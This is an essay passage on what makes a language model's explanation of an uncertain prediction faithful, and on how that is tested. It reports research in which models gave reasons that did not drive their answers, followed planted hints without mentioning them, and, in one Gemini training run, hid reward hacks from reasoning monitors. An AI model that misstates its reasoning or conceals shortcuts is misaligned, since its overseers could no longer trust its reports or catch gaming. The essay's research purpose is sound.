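A second objection comes from Hempel's view that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. An account that works equally well for "false" seems not to do this. Railton replied that people confuse good explanations with good reasons for belief. Harry's rheumatism may be a good reason to expect rain, but it doesn't explain the rain. Railton added that his model does support one strict prediction, that the stated probability exists. He admitted that checking this for a single nucleus may be impossible.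 It is much easier for a language model, because one can run the same input a thousand times.

Taylor suggests that Hempel and Railton were not really rivals, because Hempel asked about explanation as a practical goal of science, while Railton asked what it is for some facts to explain another. Hempel's position may also have been less rigid than it looks. Salmon (1977) pointed out that Hempel's inductive arguments can be read as stating how strongly the facts support an outcome, without accepting that it will happen. On that reading, the outcome no longer needs to be highly probable.

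The most awkward objection for language models comes from Railton himself, who insisted that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". Software usually samples with a pseudo-random generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so by Railton's standard the 67% doesn't explain the sampled "true".

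Suppose the system outputs "true" whenever the generator's number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.67, and that this time the number was 0.41. That number completes the explanation of the "true", just as 0.80 would have completed the explanation of a "false". Neither number has anything to do with the town or with how the model weighed the evidence, so the evidence alone did not settle the answer. A full account of the sampled answer therefore consists of an explanation of the 67% and a report of the draw. The test described above still works for everything except the draw.

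### Five criteria

If the thing to explain is the model's probability, a faithful explanation should meet five criteria:

1. The reasons it gives were operative, meaning that they affected the model's output.
2. Reasons for and against appear in proportion to their effects.
3. The live alternatives appear with their weights.
4. It names the source of the doubt.
5. Its wording is as sure as the model was, and no surer.

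Salmon provides the best support for requiring operative reasons. He constructed arguments that meet Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. One argues that John Jones's cold was gone in a week because he took vitamin C, and nearly everyone who takes it recovers that quickly. But people who don't take it recover just as fast. Another argues that Jones didn't become pregnant because he took his wife's birth control pills. These arguments would be quite good as justifications, since anyone who knew that Jones had taken vitamin C could confidently predict his recovery. They fail as explanations because neither the vitamin nor the pills made any difference to the outcome.

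Salmon also considered a barometer whose reading drops before a storm. The drop makes a storm more probable, but it makes no difference once we know that the air pressure has fallen. A word in a model's input can be like the barometer if it tends to appear next to the word that changes the prediction. Telling the two words apart requires experiments on the model, which the next section covers.

Hempel's rod is the main support for proportion, since explaining an amount requires the size of each cause. The rod example contains no reasons against the outcome, so it doesn't show that an explanation must include them. Salmon's penny example supports including them, because the penny explains the heads even though it made heads less likely. Neither philosopher required exact figures in ordinary speech. In the town example, it might be enough to say that the enrolment figure counted most and that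 the two pieces of evidence against "true" offset much of its effect.

Jeffrey and Railton support including the alternatives, because they hold that an explanation describes a process that could have ended differently and gives the probabilities involved. But their view doesn't determine which alternatives are worth mentioning. Railton accepted that even minute chances belong in a full explanation. For example, when someone opens a circuit and the light goes out, enough radioactive decays nearby could in principle have kept it glowing. A language model typically assigns some probability to every token in its vocabulary, so a complete list would be almost entirely nonsense. A reasonable compromise is to name the alternatives with substantial probability and give one combined probability for the rest.

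The support for the idea that an explanation should name the source of the doubt is more indirect. Railton's example was that 99% of people with infectious mononucleosis get swollen lymph glands. The other 1% might avoid them by pure chance, or they might all have an unidentified condition, in which case the 99% describes a population but doesn't explain any individual patient's outcome. Salmon drew a similar contrast between the decay of uranium and paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis that only a few patients develop. Doctors can hope to find out what distinguishes those patients, while physics gives no reason to expect a hidden difference between atoms that decay and atoms that don't.

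Both philosophers were writing about chance in nature, which differs from a model's uncertainty, but their reason for asking also applies to models. A model might give a probability of 67% because the evidence conflicts or because its training data included few similar cases, and someone who wants to know why the probability wasn't higher needs to know which.

The closest any philosopher discussed here comes to a rule for wording is Hempel's argument that "almost certain" is incomplete by itself, because a statement is almost certain only relative to some body of information. "The town probably grew" omits that information, whereas "Given these four pieces of evidence, the model gave 'true' a probability of two thirds" includes it without overstating the probability. Otherwise, the criterion rests on the definition of faithfulness. If a faithful explanation must represent the model's uncertainty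 accurately, then one that sounds certain about a 67% prediction is inaccurate, however good its reasons.

### What a short explanation can leave out

Few readers want all of this for every prediction. Hempel distinguished two ways an explanation can be incomplete, and called one of them rather harmless. For example, "The butter melted because I put it in a hot pan" leaves out the laws of heat, but the listener already knows the relevant part and can fill it in.

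Hempel's example of a worse kind of explanation is Freud's account of a slip of the pen. Freud found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" among his notes for September. He had few patients, one was due on 20 October, and he concluded that he had wished the date would come sooner. Hempel pointed out that, even if Freud was right about the wish, it explains only why he made some slip that expressed it, and many other slips would have done so. Hempel called this a partial explanation and noted that people often overstate how much such accounts explain. Someone who gives the main reason for a label and presents it as the explanation of the 67% makes the same mistake.

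These two cases suggest which criteria an explanation can drop. It must include the operative reasons, because without them the text isn't about the model. There is little reason to drop matched wording, since "leaned towards" is hardly longer than "determined". The alternatives can be left out when there are only two labels, because anyone who reads "67% true" can work out the 33%. With five possible verdicts, readers can't work out how the model divided the remainder, so the explanation has to include at least the main alternative.

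The source of the uncertainty is usually the easiest part of an explanation to omit. If the explanation gives reasons on both sides, readers can see that the evidence conflicts. The explanation should include the source when the uncertainty comes from something else, such as a lack of similar cases in the training data, because a list of evidence would not reveal that.

Proportion is harder to shorten safely. Small reasons can go, but cutting every reason on one side changes the probability that the remaining reasons would lead a reader to expect. For the town, one sentence may be enough:

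> The model gave odds of about two to one in favour of "true", mainly because school enrolment rose. The shorter electoral roll and the fall in bus journeys lowered those odds.

This leaves out the water connections, which moved the model only from 60% to 67%. A writer with room for only one reason can still be accurate by claiming less: "The rise in school enrolment tipped the model towards 'true', at about two to one." That sentence explains the label and reports the probability, but doesn't explain why the probability was 67%.

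## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A language model writes its reasons in the same way as any other text, so it can state a reason that had no effect on its answer. When asked why it called the claim about the town true, it usually writes what a sensible person would write. It might well cite rising school enrolment as evidence that the town grew, even if its answer came from something nobody would cite, such as a tendency to pick the first option listed.

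People, too, can give reasons for a choice that leave out what influenced it. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned the position.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an unusually clear example of a language model misdescribing how it reached an answer. Researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly. An estimate somewhere in the nineties and a final 5 give 95. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1.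 Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) is the technical paper behind this work.

The schoolbook method justifies 95 well, because anyone who follows it can be sure the answer is right, but it is wrong as an explanation of how the model got it.

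Tracing can also confirm an explanation. When Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step for the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. When it was given a cosine that was too hard for it and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. But tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and a person needs hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words. Most tests therefore change the model's input and compare its outputs instead.

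### Planted hints

In a planted-hint test, a model answers the same multiple-choice question twice. The second time, the question includes a hint that points to a different option from the one the model first chose, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenter checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

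Miles Turpin and others applied this idea to chains of thought in 2023. One of their cues was a set of example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote reasoning that justified it on other grounds, almost never mentioning the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39% of the time.

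Training can greatly change how often models report the cues that influenced their answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge such cues, then trained it further in a setting that rewarded following cues to wrong answers. The resulting model mentioned the cue's influence up to 94% of the time, and only 6% of its responses exploited a cue without mentioning it, compared with 88% without the first stage of training.

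When a model is unsure, its answer can change even if the input doesn't. If a language model samples "true" for the town 67% of the time, two runs on the same input will disagree about 44% of the time, so a single change of answer after a hint proves very little. The experimenter has to run the model many times both with and without the hint, and compare how often it answers "true" in each case.

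Failing a planted-hint test is more informative than passing one. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it has left out a real cause, so its account is incomplete at best. A model that passes has reported one conspicuous cause, which is little evidence about its other stated reasons. It might also mention every hint it receives, including those that didn't affect its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models are less easily swayed by such hints, which leaves fewer cases to test.

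### Training that discourages mentioning a cause

A model can also stop mentioning a cause that still affects its answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacks* (ways to score well on a task without doing what it asks) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

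The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. If that 26% also applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

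This run was small and didn't feed into any product. The result is more convincing because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparison run where the training process couldn't see the model's reasoning. The commentator thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning.

The result also means that if a developer has penalised a model for admitting some kind of influence, the absence of that admission from an explanation in a planted-hint test is weak evidence that the influence was absent.

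### Changing the evidence

A *counterfactual test* changes the input and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. It can examine the reasons that an explanation actually gives, as well as causes that an experimenter has added. The simplest change is a deletion. In the town example, where each piece of evidence multiplies the model's odds by a fixed amount, deleting the pieces one at a time has these effects:

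| Deleted evidence | Probability of "true" without it | Shift from 67% | New label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School enrolment rose | 25% | 42 points down | Yes |
| The water company connected more homes | 60% | 7 points down | No |
| The electoral roll got shorter | 80% | 13 points up | No |
| Bus journeys fell | 80% | 13 points up | No |

A test that counts only label changes treats enrolment as the only evidence that mattered, so an explanation that mentions nothing else passes. This is a serious weakness when the model is unsure. Deleting evidence against an answer makes the answer more probable, so with two labels it can never change the label. The test therefore can't catch an explanation that omits all the evidence against the answer.

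In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel, Heess and colleagues make a related criticism of a test that Pepa Atanasova and others introduced in 2023. That test inserts a word into the input and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions the word. Siegel and colleagues note that it would count an insertion that moved a probability from 49% to 51% as relevant, because the label changed, but one that moved it from 1% to 49% as irrelevant. A model could also pass every time by copying the whole input, including the inserted word, into its explanation.

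Their alternative, the *Correlational Counterfactual Test*, asks whether explanations are more likely to mention a word when the word had a larger effect. To measure the effect, it uses the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the insertion, P, and after it, Q:

> TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all the labels x. Halving it avoids counting the same shift twice, since any probability one label loses goes to others. For the town, deleting the enrolment figure lowers the probability of "true" by 0.42 and raises that of "false" by 0.42, so the distance is 0.42.

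The experimenter repeats this for many insertions and notes each time whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Suppose m explanations mention it and n don't. The score is then:

> CCT = (mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if not mentioned) / (standard deviation of TVD) × √(mn) / (m + n)

This is the ordinary correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that mentions don't indicate how much a word mattered. Copying the whole input no longer helps, because a model that does so mentions important and unimportant words alike.

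In one case, the input described people riding in a carriage behind four horses, and Llama 2 70B had to decide whether this implied that the horses were scrawny. Its explanation was that they might or might not be. After the experimenters inserted "joyous" before "horses", the model's probabilities shifted by 0.7, and the new explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The score rises when a large shift comes with an explanation that mentions the inserted word.

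Siegel and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models on three sets of questions. When the largest model answered before explaining, it scored 0.41 on questions like the one about the horses, 0.17 on spotting which of two sentences violates common sense, and 0.08 on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On the older test, the multiple-choice explanations had looked the most faithful. They were long and repeated much of the input, so they often included the words that mattered, but they included words that didn't matter almost as often. Putting the explanation before the answer raised the largest model's score on one set of questions and lowered it on the other two.

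These models are old, and the insertions were single adjectives and adverbs. The test also has limits that would remain with better models, as the town shows. Applying the formula to the four deletions (far too few for a real correlation) gives 0.40 for the justification, which mentions enrolment and the water connections. An explanation that mentions enrolment, the electoral roll and the buses scores 0.52. But one that mentions only enrolment scores 0.98, because the other three shifts are much smaller. A high score therefore means that an explanation picks out the large influences, but the explanation may still omit smaller ones that together account for much of the doubt.

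The distance also has no direction, so an explanation that cited the shorter electoral roll as a sign of growth would score the same as one that cited it as a sign of decline. Siegel and colleagues say that their test doesn't examine how an explanation uses a word, and they suggest extending it to explanations that assign weights to features. Other researchers have since adapted the test to changes in entropy.

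### Supplying what the model said was missing

A model's stated reason for rejecting an option is often that the option lacks something. Such a reason is easy to test by supplying what was missing and asking again. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* with small open models choosing among candidate answers, mostly films and people.

One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B received short profiles of six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its explanation was that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to the profile giving 2010 as the year the director died, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. When he instead added an unrelated sentence about a season of Chilean football, the model kept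 its original choice. The 2010 date was false, but that doesn't undermine the test, because the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing.

Most cases were less clear. In the first group of three models, with four options per question, Rastogi could compare about 380 cases. In 25 of them, the model switched to the rejected option when he supplied the missing fact but not when he supplied an irrelevant sentence. In 7, it did the reverse. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 5 extra switches per 100 cases. In a second group of three models, the counts were 10 and 6, too close to show a difference. About a third of the specific claims about missing information were also false, because the profile contained that information.

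Rastogi's strongest result concerned which options the model named, not the content of its reasons. With six options, adding the same irrelevant sentence to an option moved the model's choice there more often when the model had named that option as rejected than when it hadn't mentioned it. The effect favored the named option in 36 cases and the unmentioned one in 9. One possible reason is that the named option was usually the runner-up. Before any editing, it had about twice the probability of the unmentioned one, so a small change could more easily make it the top choice.

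When these models named an option they had ruled out, it tended to be one they might well have chosen, which helps show where they were uncertain. The reason they gave for ruling it out was much less reliable.

The test can also miss a reason that influenced the model's choice. If a missing date was one of several things that counted against an option, supplying it could make the option more probable without changing the choice. The model's probabilities did move in that direction, by about 4 percentage points on average in the first group. However, the supplied facts were often more fluent than the irrelevant sentences, and the effect on choices was weaker when the two were most similar in fluency. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

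### Asking the model what would change its answer

One can also ask the model what would have changed its answer, and then test its reply. An accurate reply would be especially useful for showing uncertainty, because it would reveal how close the decision was. For the town, "I would have said 'false' if school enrolment had not risen" is correct. "I would have said 'false' if the water company had not connected more homes" is incorrect, because the model would still have been at 60%. "I would have said 'false' if all four figures had fallen sharply" is no doubt correct, but the change is so extreme that it reveals almost nothing about how close the decision was.

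Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models tend to make one of these two mistakes. They used three prediction tasks, about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each had at most four features, so they could collect a model's answer to every possible input and find the smallest change that would alter its prediction. They then asked seven models to edit an input so that the prediction would change, and gave each edited input back to the same model in a fresh conversation.

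The edits usually changed the prediction, but they were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in changing its own prediction every time. But when it edited a cheaper house to be worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Across all the models and tasks, only about 3% of the edits were the smallest that would have worked.

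When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models generally changed too little. On the income task, the share of edits that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Every model found the smallest working edit in less than a third of cases on each task. Unstable predictions don't seem to be the cause. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording.

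Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to make minimal edits to film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that changed a model's prediction rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Most edits also kept the text close to the original.

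The two studies are compatible, because an edit can leave most of a review intact and still go well past the point where the prediction changes. Replacing one "good" with "appalling" changes a single word but may change the model's output a lot. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits stayed to the original text, but not how far they went past the point where the prediction changed, which someone would need to know to judge how sure the model was.

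They also asked the models to identify the key evidence for a prediction before editing the text. This made the edits smaller and more likely to match the passages that people had marked as important, so the explanations were more plausible. But the edits changed the model's prediction less often, so the explanations were less faithful.

A successful edit shows that the change is enough to alter the prediction. It doesn't show that the edited feature was the main reason for the original answer, because other edits could have had the same effect.

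### Predicting what the model will do next

These tests each check a particular reason. Another approach tests whether the explanation as a whole helps someone predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. For example, if a model's explanation gives a patient's age as the main reason for diagnosing heart disease, reading it should help someone predict the model's diagnosis for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

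Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and explained its answers. Another language model was then given a question, the first model's answer and a second case that differed from the original in at most two features. It predicted how the first model would answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, and the second case in each pair came from real data rather than artificial edits.

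The improvement can't be large if the predictor was already right most of the time. The researchers therefore divided it by the largest improvement possible:

> Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%.

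Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The gains varied widely by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. This is probably the best evidence so far that current models' explanations contain information about how the models decide.

Some explanations misled all five predictors. This happened in 6% to 15% of cases for the models whose figures the paper lists. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

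Much of the gain also isn't specific to the model. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. These outside explanations produced average gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. So around nine tenths of the benefit was available from another system that had seen only the question and the answer. The models' own explanations had a small advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across all five families, which suggests some access to their own workings. An outside explanation may still be accurate, since two models can rely on the same features. But a prediction test can't easily separate an explanation of one model's behaviour from a good general account of why similar cases get that answer.

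In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar overlap in three smaller models that answered questions about a passage of text. The predictor guessed a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised the predictor's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, whereas chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24. When the predictor used Llama's chains of thought to guess the other two models' answers, its accuracy still rose by 18 points on average, compared with 24 when it guessed Llama's own answers.

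Hong and Roth also tried explanations based on measurements rather than the model's own account. They found the sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer and reported it in a fixed template, which helped by 10 to 17 points. When another language model rewrote the measured evidence as a fluent explanation, the benefit shrank to about 2 points.

Prediction tests treat uncertainty as a nuisance. If a model samples "true" 67% of the time, even someone who understands it perfectly can guess its answer correctly only about two times in three. Mayne, Kang and colleagues repeatedly ran two of the models they tested and estimated that, given the variation in answers, the largest possible gain was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gain was about 35% for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. For a model that is often unsure, it would make more sense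 for the predictor to estimate the model's probability than to guess a single answer.

In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers found that explanations helped predict the model's behaviour more when the model stated higher confidence in its answer. If this holds up, explanations are least informative about a model's behaviour when its uncertainty most needs explaining. This may simply be because an unsure model's answers to similar cases are harder to predict, so the correlation alone doesn't show that an unsure model's stated reasons are less accurate.

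### Correct, self-critical and consistent explanations

Readers without access to such tests may rely on other signs that an explanation is faithful, such as a correct answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this sign in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by training small models on artificial arithmetic problems whose solutions a program could verify step by step. The models saw only valid solutions in training. On familiar problems, correct answers almost always came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps. More than half of these flawed solutions passed every check of grammar and arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities.

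In another experiment, the researchers trained models on problems paired with solutions to different problems. These models still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, although none of their written solutions was valid. The validity of the written steps doesn't prove how a model reached its answer. But if a third of correct answers can come with steps that don't support them, a correct answer is poor evidence that the stated reasons are valid.

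Frank self-criticism isn't reliable evidence either. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts with the ages of their writers, then revealed the right answers and asked the models what had led to their choices. One model mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Without background information about the texts, that model was the least accurate and most confident of the six. Three texts are a very small sample, but the case shows that a model can fluently describe a common human bias without judging any better.

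One can also ask a model how confident it is in its explanation, rather than in its answer. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with three GPT models on arithmetic and common-sense questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 94% and was usually close to 100%, so it was almost no help in deciding which explanations to trust.

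Consistency was a better sign of faithfulness. They reworded each question in ten ways, or sampled five answers to the same wording, and measured how much the explanations agreed. On most of the question sets, more consistent explanations tended to be more faithful. To measure the faithfulness of chains of thought, they cut the reasoning off early and checked whether the model gave the same answer anyway, which would suggest that the rest of the reasoning had little effect on the answer. The evidence is weak, since it comes from old models and compares averages over only five sets of questions.

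Consistency is also a limited test, because reasons that stay the same across runs may reflect only a learned way of explaining. A model that has learned to explain addition from schoolbooks could describe carrying the 1 on every run, however it computes the sum. Inconsistent reasons are still a warning sign, since a model that cites enrolment on one run and bus journeys on the next can't be giving the main reason for the same prediction both times.

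## How listing only favourable evidence overstates confidence

An account that leaves out the reasons against a prediction can make the prediction look much more certain than it was, even if every reason it gives affected the model and is described accurately.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a parable. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one contains a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one, but none is conclusive. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. A curious inquirer lists all the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and writes at the bottom of the page that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

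A clever arguer offers to work for the owner of box A or the owner of box B, whichever pays more. The owner of box B offers more, so the arguer first writes at the bottom of his page that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with signs that favour box B, such as its blue stamp, and leaves out every sign that favours box A.

The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, whereas the arguer's conclusion depended only on who paid him. A companion essay, *Rationalization*, describes the inquirer as working forward from evidence to a conclusion and the arguer as working backward from a conclusion to selected evidence.

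A language model that writes a post-hoc rationale also starts from a fixed conclusion, but it may have reached that conclusion by weighing all the evidence. The 67% for the town was based on all four pieces of evidence, even if the reasons written afterwards mention only two.

*Filtered evidence* is evidence that someone chose to present because it favours a conclusion. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, such evidence can be highly misleading but can still be useful to a careful reader.

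### The calculation in odds

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating on several independent pieces means multiplying the prior odds by each likelihood ratio.

Suppose that the claim-checking model weighs evidence correctly and starts from even odds. Suppose also that the four pieces are closer to each other in strength than in the earlier example:

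| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds on "true" so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| School enrolment rose | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The water company connected more homes | 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| The electoral roll got shorter | 1/2 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Bus journeys fell | 1/3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

A reader who learns only about the school and the water company, and takes that to be all the evidence, arrives at odds of 12 to 1, or 92%. She gives "false" a probability of 8%, when the model gave it 33%, even though every sentence she read was true and her arithmetic was correct.

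Telling her the model's probability helps only if she understands that it already accounts for the two favourable facts. If she takes the 67% as a starting point and counts them again, she multiplies odds of 2 to 1 by 12 and reaches 24 to 1, or 96%.

Leaving out the prior can also mislead her. If only one town in five grew last year, the prior odds are 1 to 4. The two favourable facts then give a probability of 75%, but all four pieces of evidence give 33%, so the correct verdict is "false".

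### Weights of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to see what an omission costs. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defines the weight of a piece of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. He worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, and Turing's unit for these weights was the deciban:

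> weight in decibans = 10 log₁₀ (likelihood ratio)

The final log-odds are the initial log-odds plus the weights. Even odds have a logarithm of zero, so for the town:

> 0 + 6.0 + 4.8 − 3.0 − 4.8 = 3.0 decibans

Three decibans correspond to odds of 2 to 1. The one-sided list adds up to 10.8 decibans, so it overstates the case by 7.8. I. J. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest weight of evidence people can detect.

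Good compared positive and negative weights to the weights in the two pans of the scales held by Themis, the Greek goddess of justice. In a later paper, *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (2003), he credits David Hume with an early version of the idea. Hume wrote in 1748 that when arguments conflict, the stronger side justifies only the assurance that "remains after deducting the inferior".

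The weights can simply be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Otherwise, as Good points out, one has to count the weight each piece adds given those already considered. For example, a new housing estate could have raised both school enrolment and water connections. A reader who already knew about enrolment should then give the water connections less than 4.8 decibans. In the extreme case, the same evidence is used twice and the second use has zero weight, which is why the 96% above was wrong.

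Good's survey also gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded, and each other result multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average factor per throw is therefore 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Turing had found that the expected factor in favour of a false hypothesis is always 1.

Reporting only favourable evidence removes this protection. Suppose someone throws a fair die 12 times and gets two sixes, the average number. Starting from even odds, all 12 results together put the chance that the die is loaded at 30%. If he reports only the sixes, a reader who doesn't allow for the selection reaches 80%. Each six doubles her odds that the die is loaded, and each unreported throw leaves them unchanged. The average factor per throw is therefore 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 1, or 7/6, which compounds to more than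 6 over 12 throws. With enough throws, he could make her almost certain that a fair die was loaded.

### Showing both sides

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses weights of evidence to explain a classifier's predictions. Its display has a bar for each input feature, coloured by whether the feature favours the prediction or counts against it. The display also shows the prior log-odds and the total separately, because people tend to neglect base rates.

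Ten people who worked with machine learning tested the display. Seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, but participants could still answer questions about a model for which the priors mattered. Some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. So unfavourable evidence needs a clear label as well as a place on the chart. "The electoral roll got shorter, which counted against growth" is harder to misread than a bar marked −3.0.

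A display like this is faithful only if its weights are the model's own. Many classifiers don't compute the probabilities that the formula requires, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate them by fitting a second model to the classifier's predictions. In their tests on artificial data, the estimates became more accurate with more samples and less accurate with more features. They warn that results could differ for other kinds of model.

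A short explanation doesn't have to list every weight of evidence. Good suggests that "the whole truth" could mean a summary with the same weight as the full evidence, for every hypothesis under consideration. He adds that in practice a summary can only approximate this.

In the town example, the water connections and the bus journeys happen to cancel out, since 3 × 1/3 = 1. The explanation "School enrolment rose, but the electoral roll got shorter" therefore supports the same 2 to 1 odds as the full list. Like the one-sided list, it mentions only two of the four influences on the model, but it doesn't overstate the model's confidence.

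### What a reader can infer from the selection

Readers don't have to take a filtered list at face value. Yudkowsky argues that a reader should update on the fact that this speaker chose to say this, which is different from the fact itself. In his example, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads depends on how he chose which flips to report:

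| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| He picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them either way | 89% |
| He wanted to report three heads and had at least three to choose from | 59% |
| He reported every head, so the other seven flips were tails | 6% |

In the Monty Hall problem, the value of switching also depends on how the evidence was selected. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, and the host opens door 2, revealing an empty room. If the host always opens a door the contestant didn't pick and always reveals an empty room, switching to door 3 wins two times in three. If he opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant's first choice was right, switching always loses.

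Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but can't lie, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something, she assumes the worst about it, so a salesman who knows she will reason this way does best by disclosing everything that matters to her decision.

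This result applies to the town if the reader knows that the model read four figures and how much each could have shifted the odds. Suppose the electoral roll could only have grown or shrunk. If it had grown, a writer arguing for "true" would have mentioned it. He didn't, so it must have shrunk, and the reader multiplies her odds by 1/2. Similar reasoning about the buses gives a factor of 1/3. Her odds fall from 12:1 to 2:1, which matches the model's 67%, even though nobody told her about the unfavourable evidence.

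The argument still works if the figure can take many values. If the reader took silence about the roll to mean an average figure, every writer with a better one would report it. The reader would then expect a below-average figure from writers who stayed silent, so those with average figures would report them too. This continues until only writers with the worst figure have a reason to stay silent.

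Milgrom's proof is more general. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he conceals data only when the buyer's estimate of the product will be at least as high as it would be under full disclosure. But a buyer who understands his strategy is right on average, so if her estimates were too high in some cases, they would have to be too low in others. The salesman would never choose a report that made them too low, so they are never too high either, and concealing data gains him nothing.

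### When the reader doesn't know what was available

Milgrom notes that his result depends on the extreme assumption that the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Someone reading about a model's prediction often can't check such a statement. If the model searched for its own evidence, she may not know whether it found anything about buses.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a speaker who may lack the relevant information, when only he knows whether he has it. His silence could then mean that he has nothing to disclose, so the pressure to disclose no longer makes him reveal everything.

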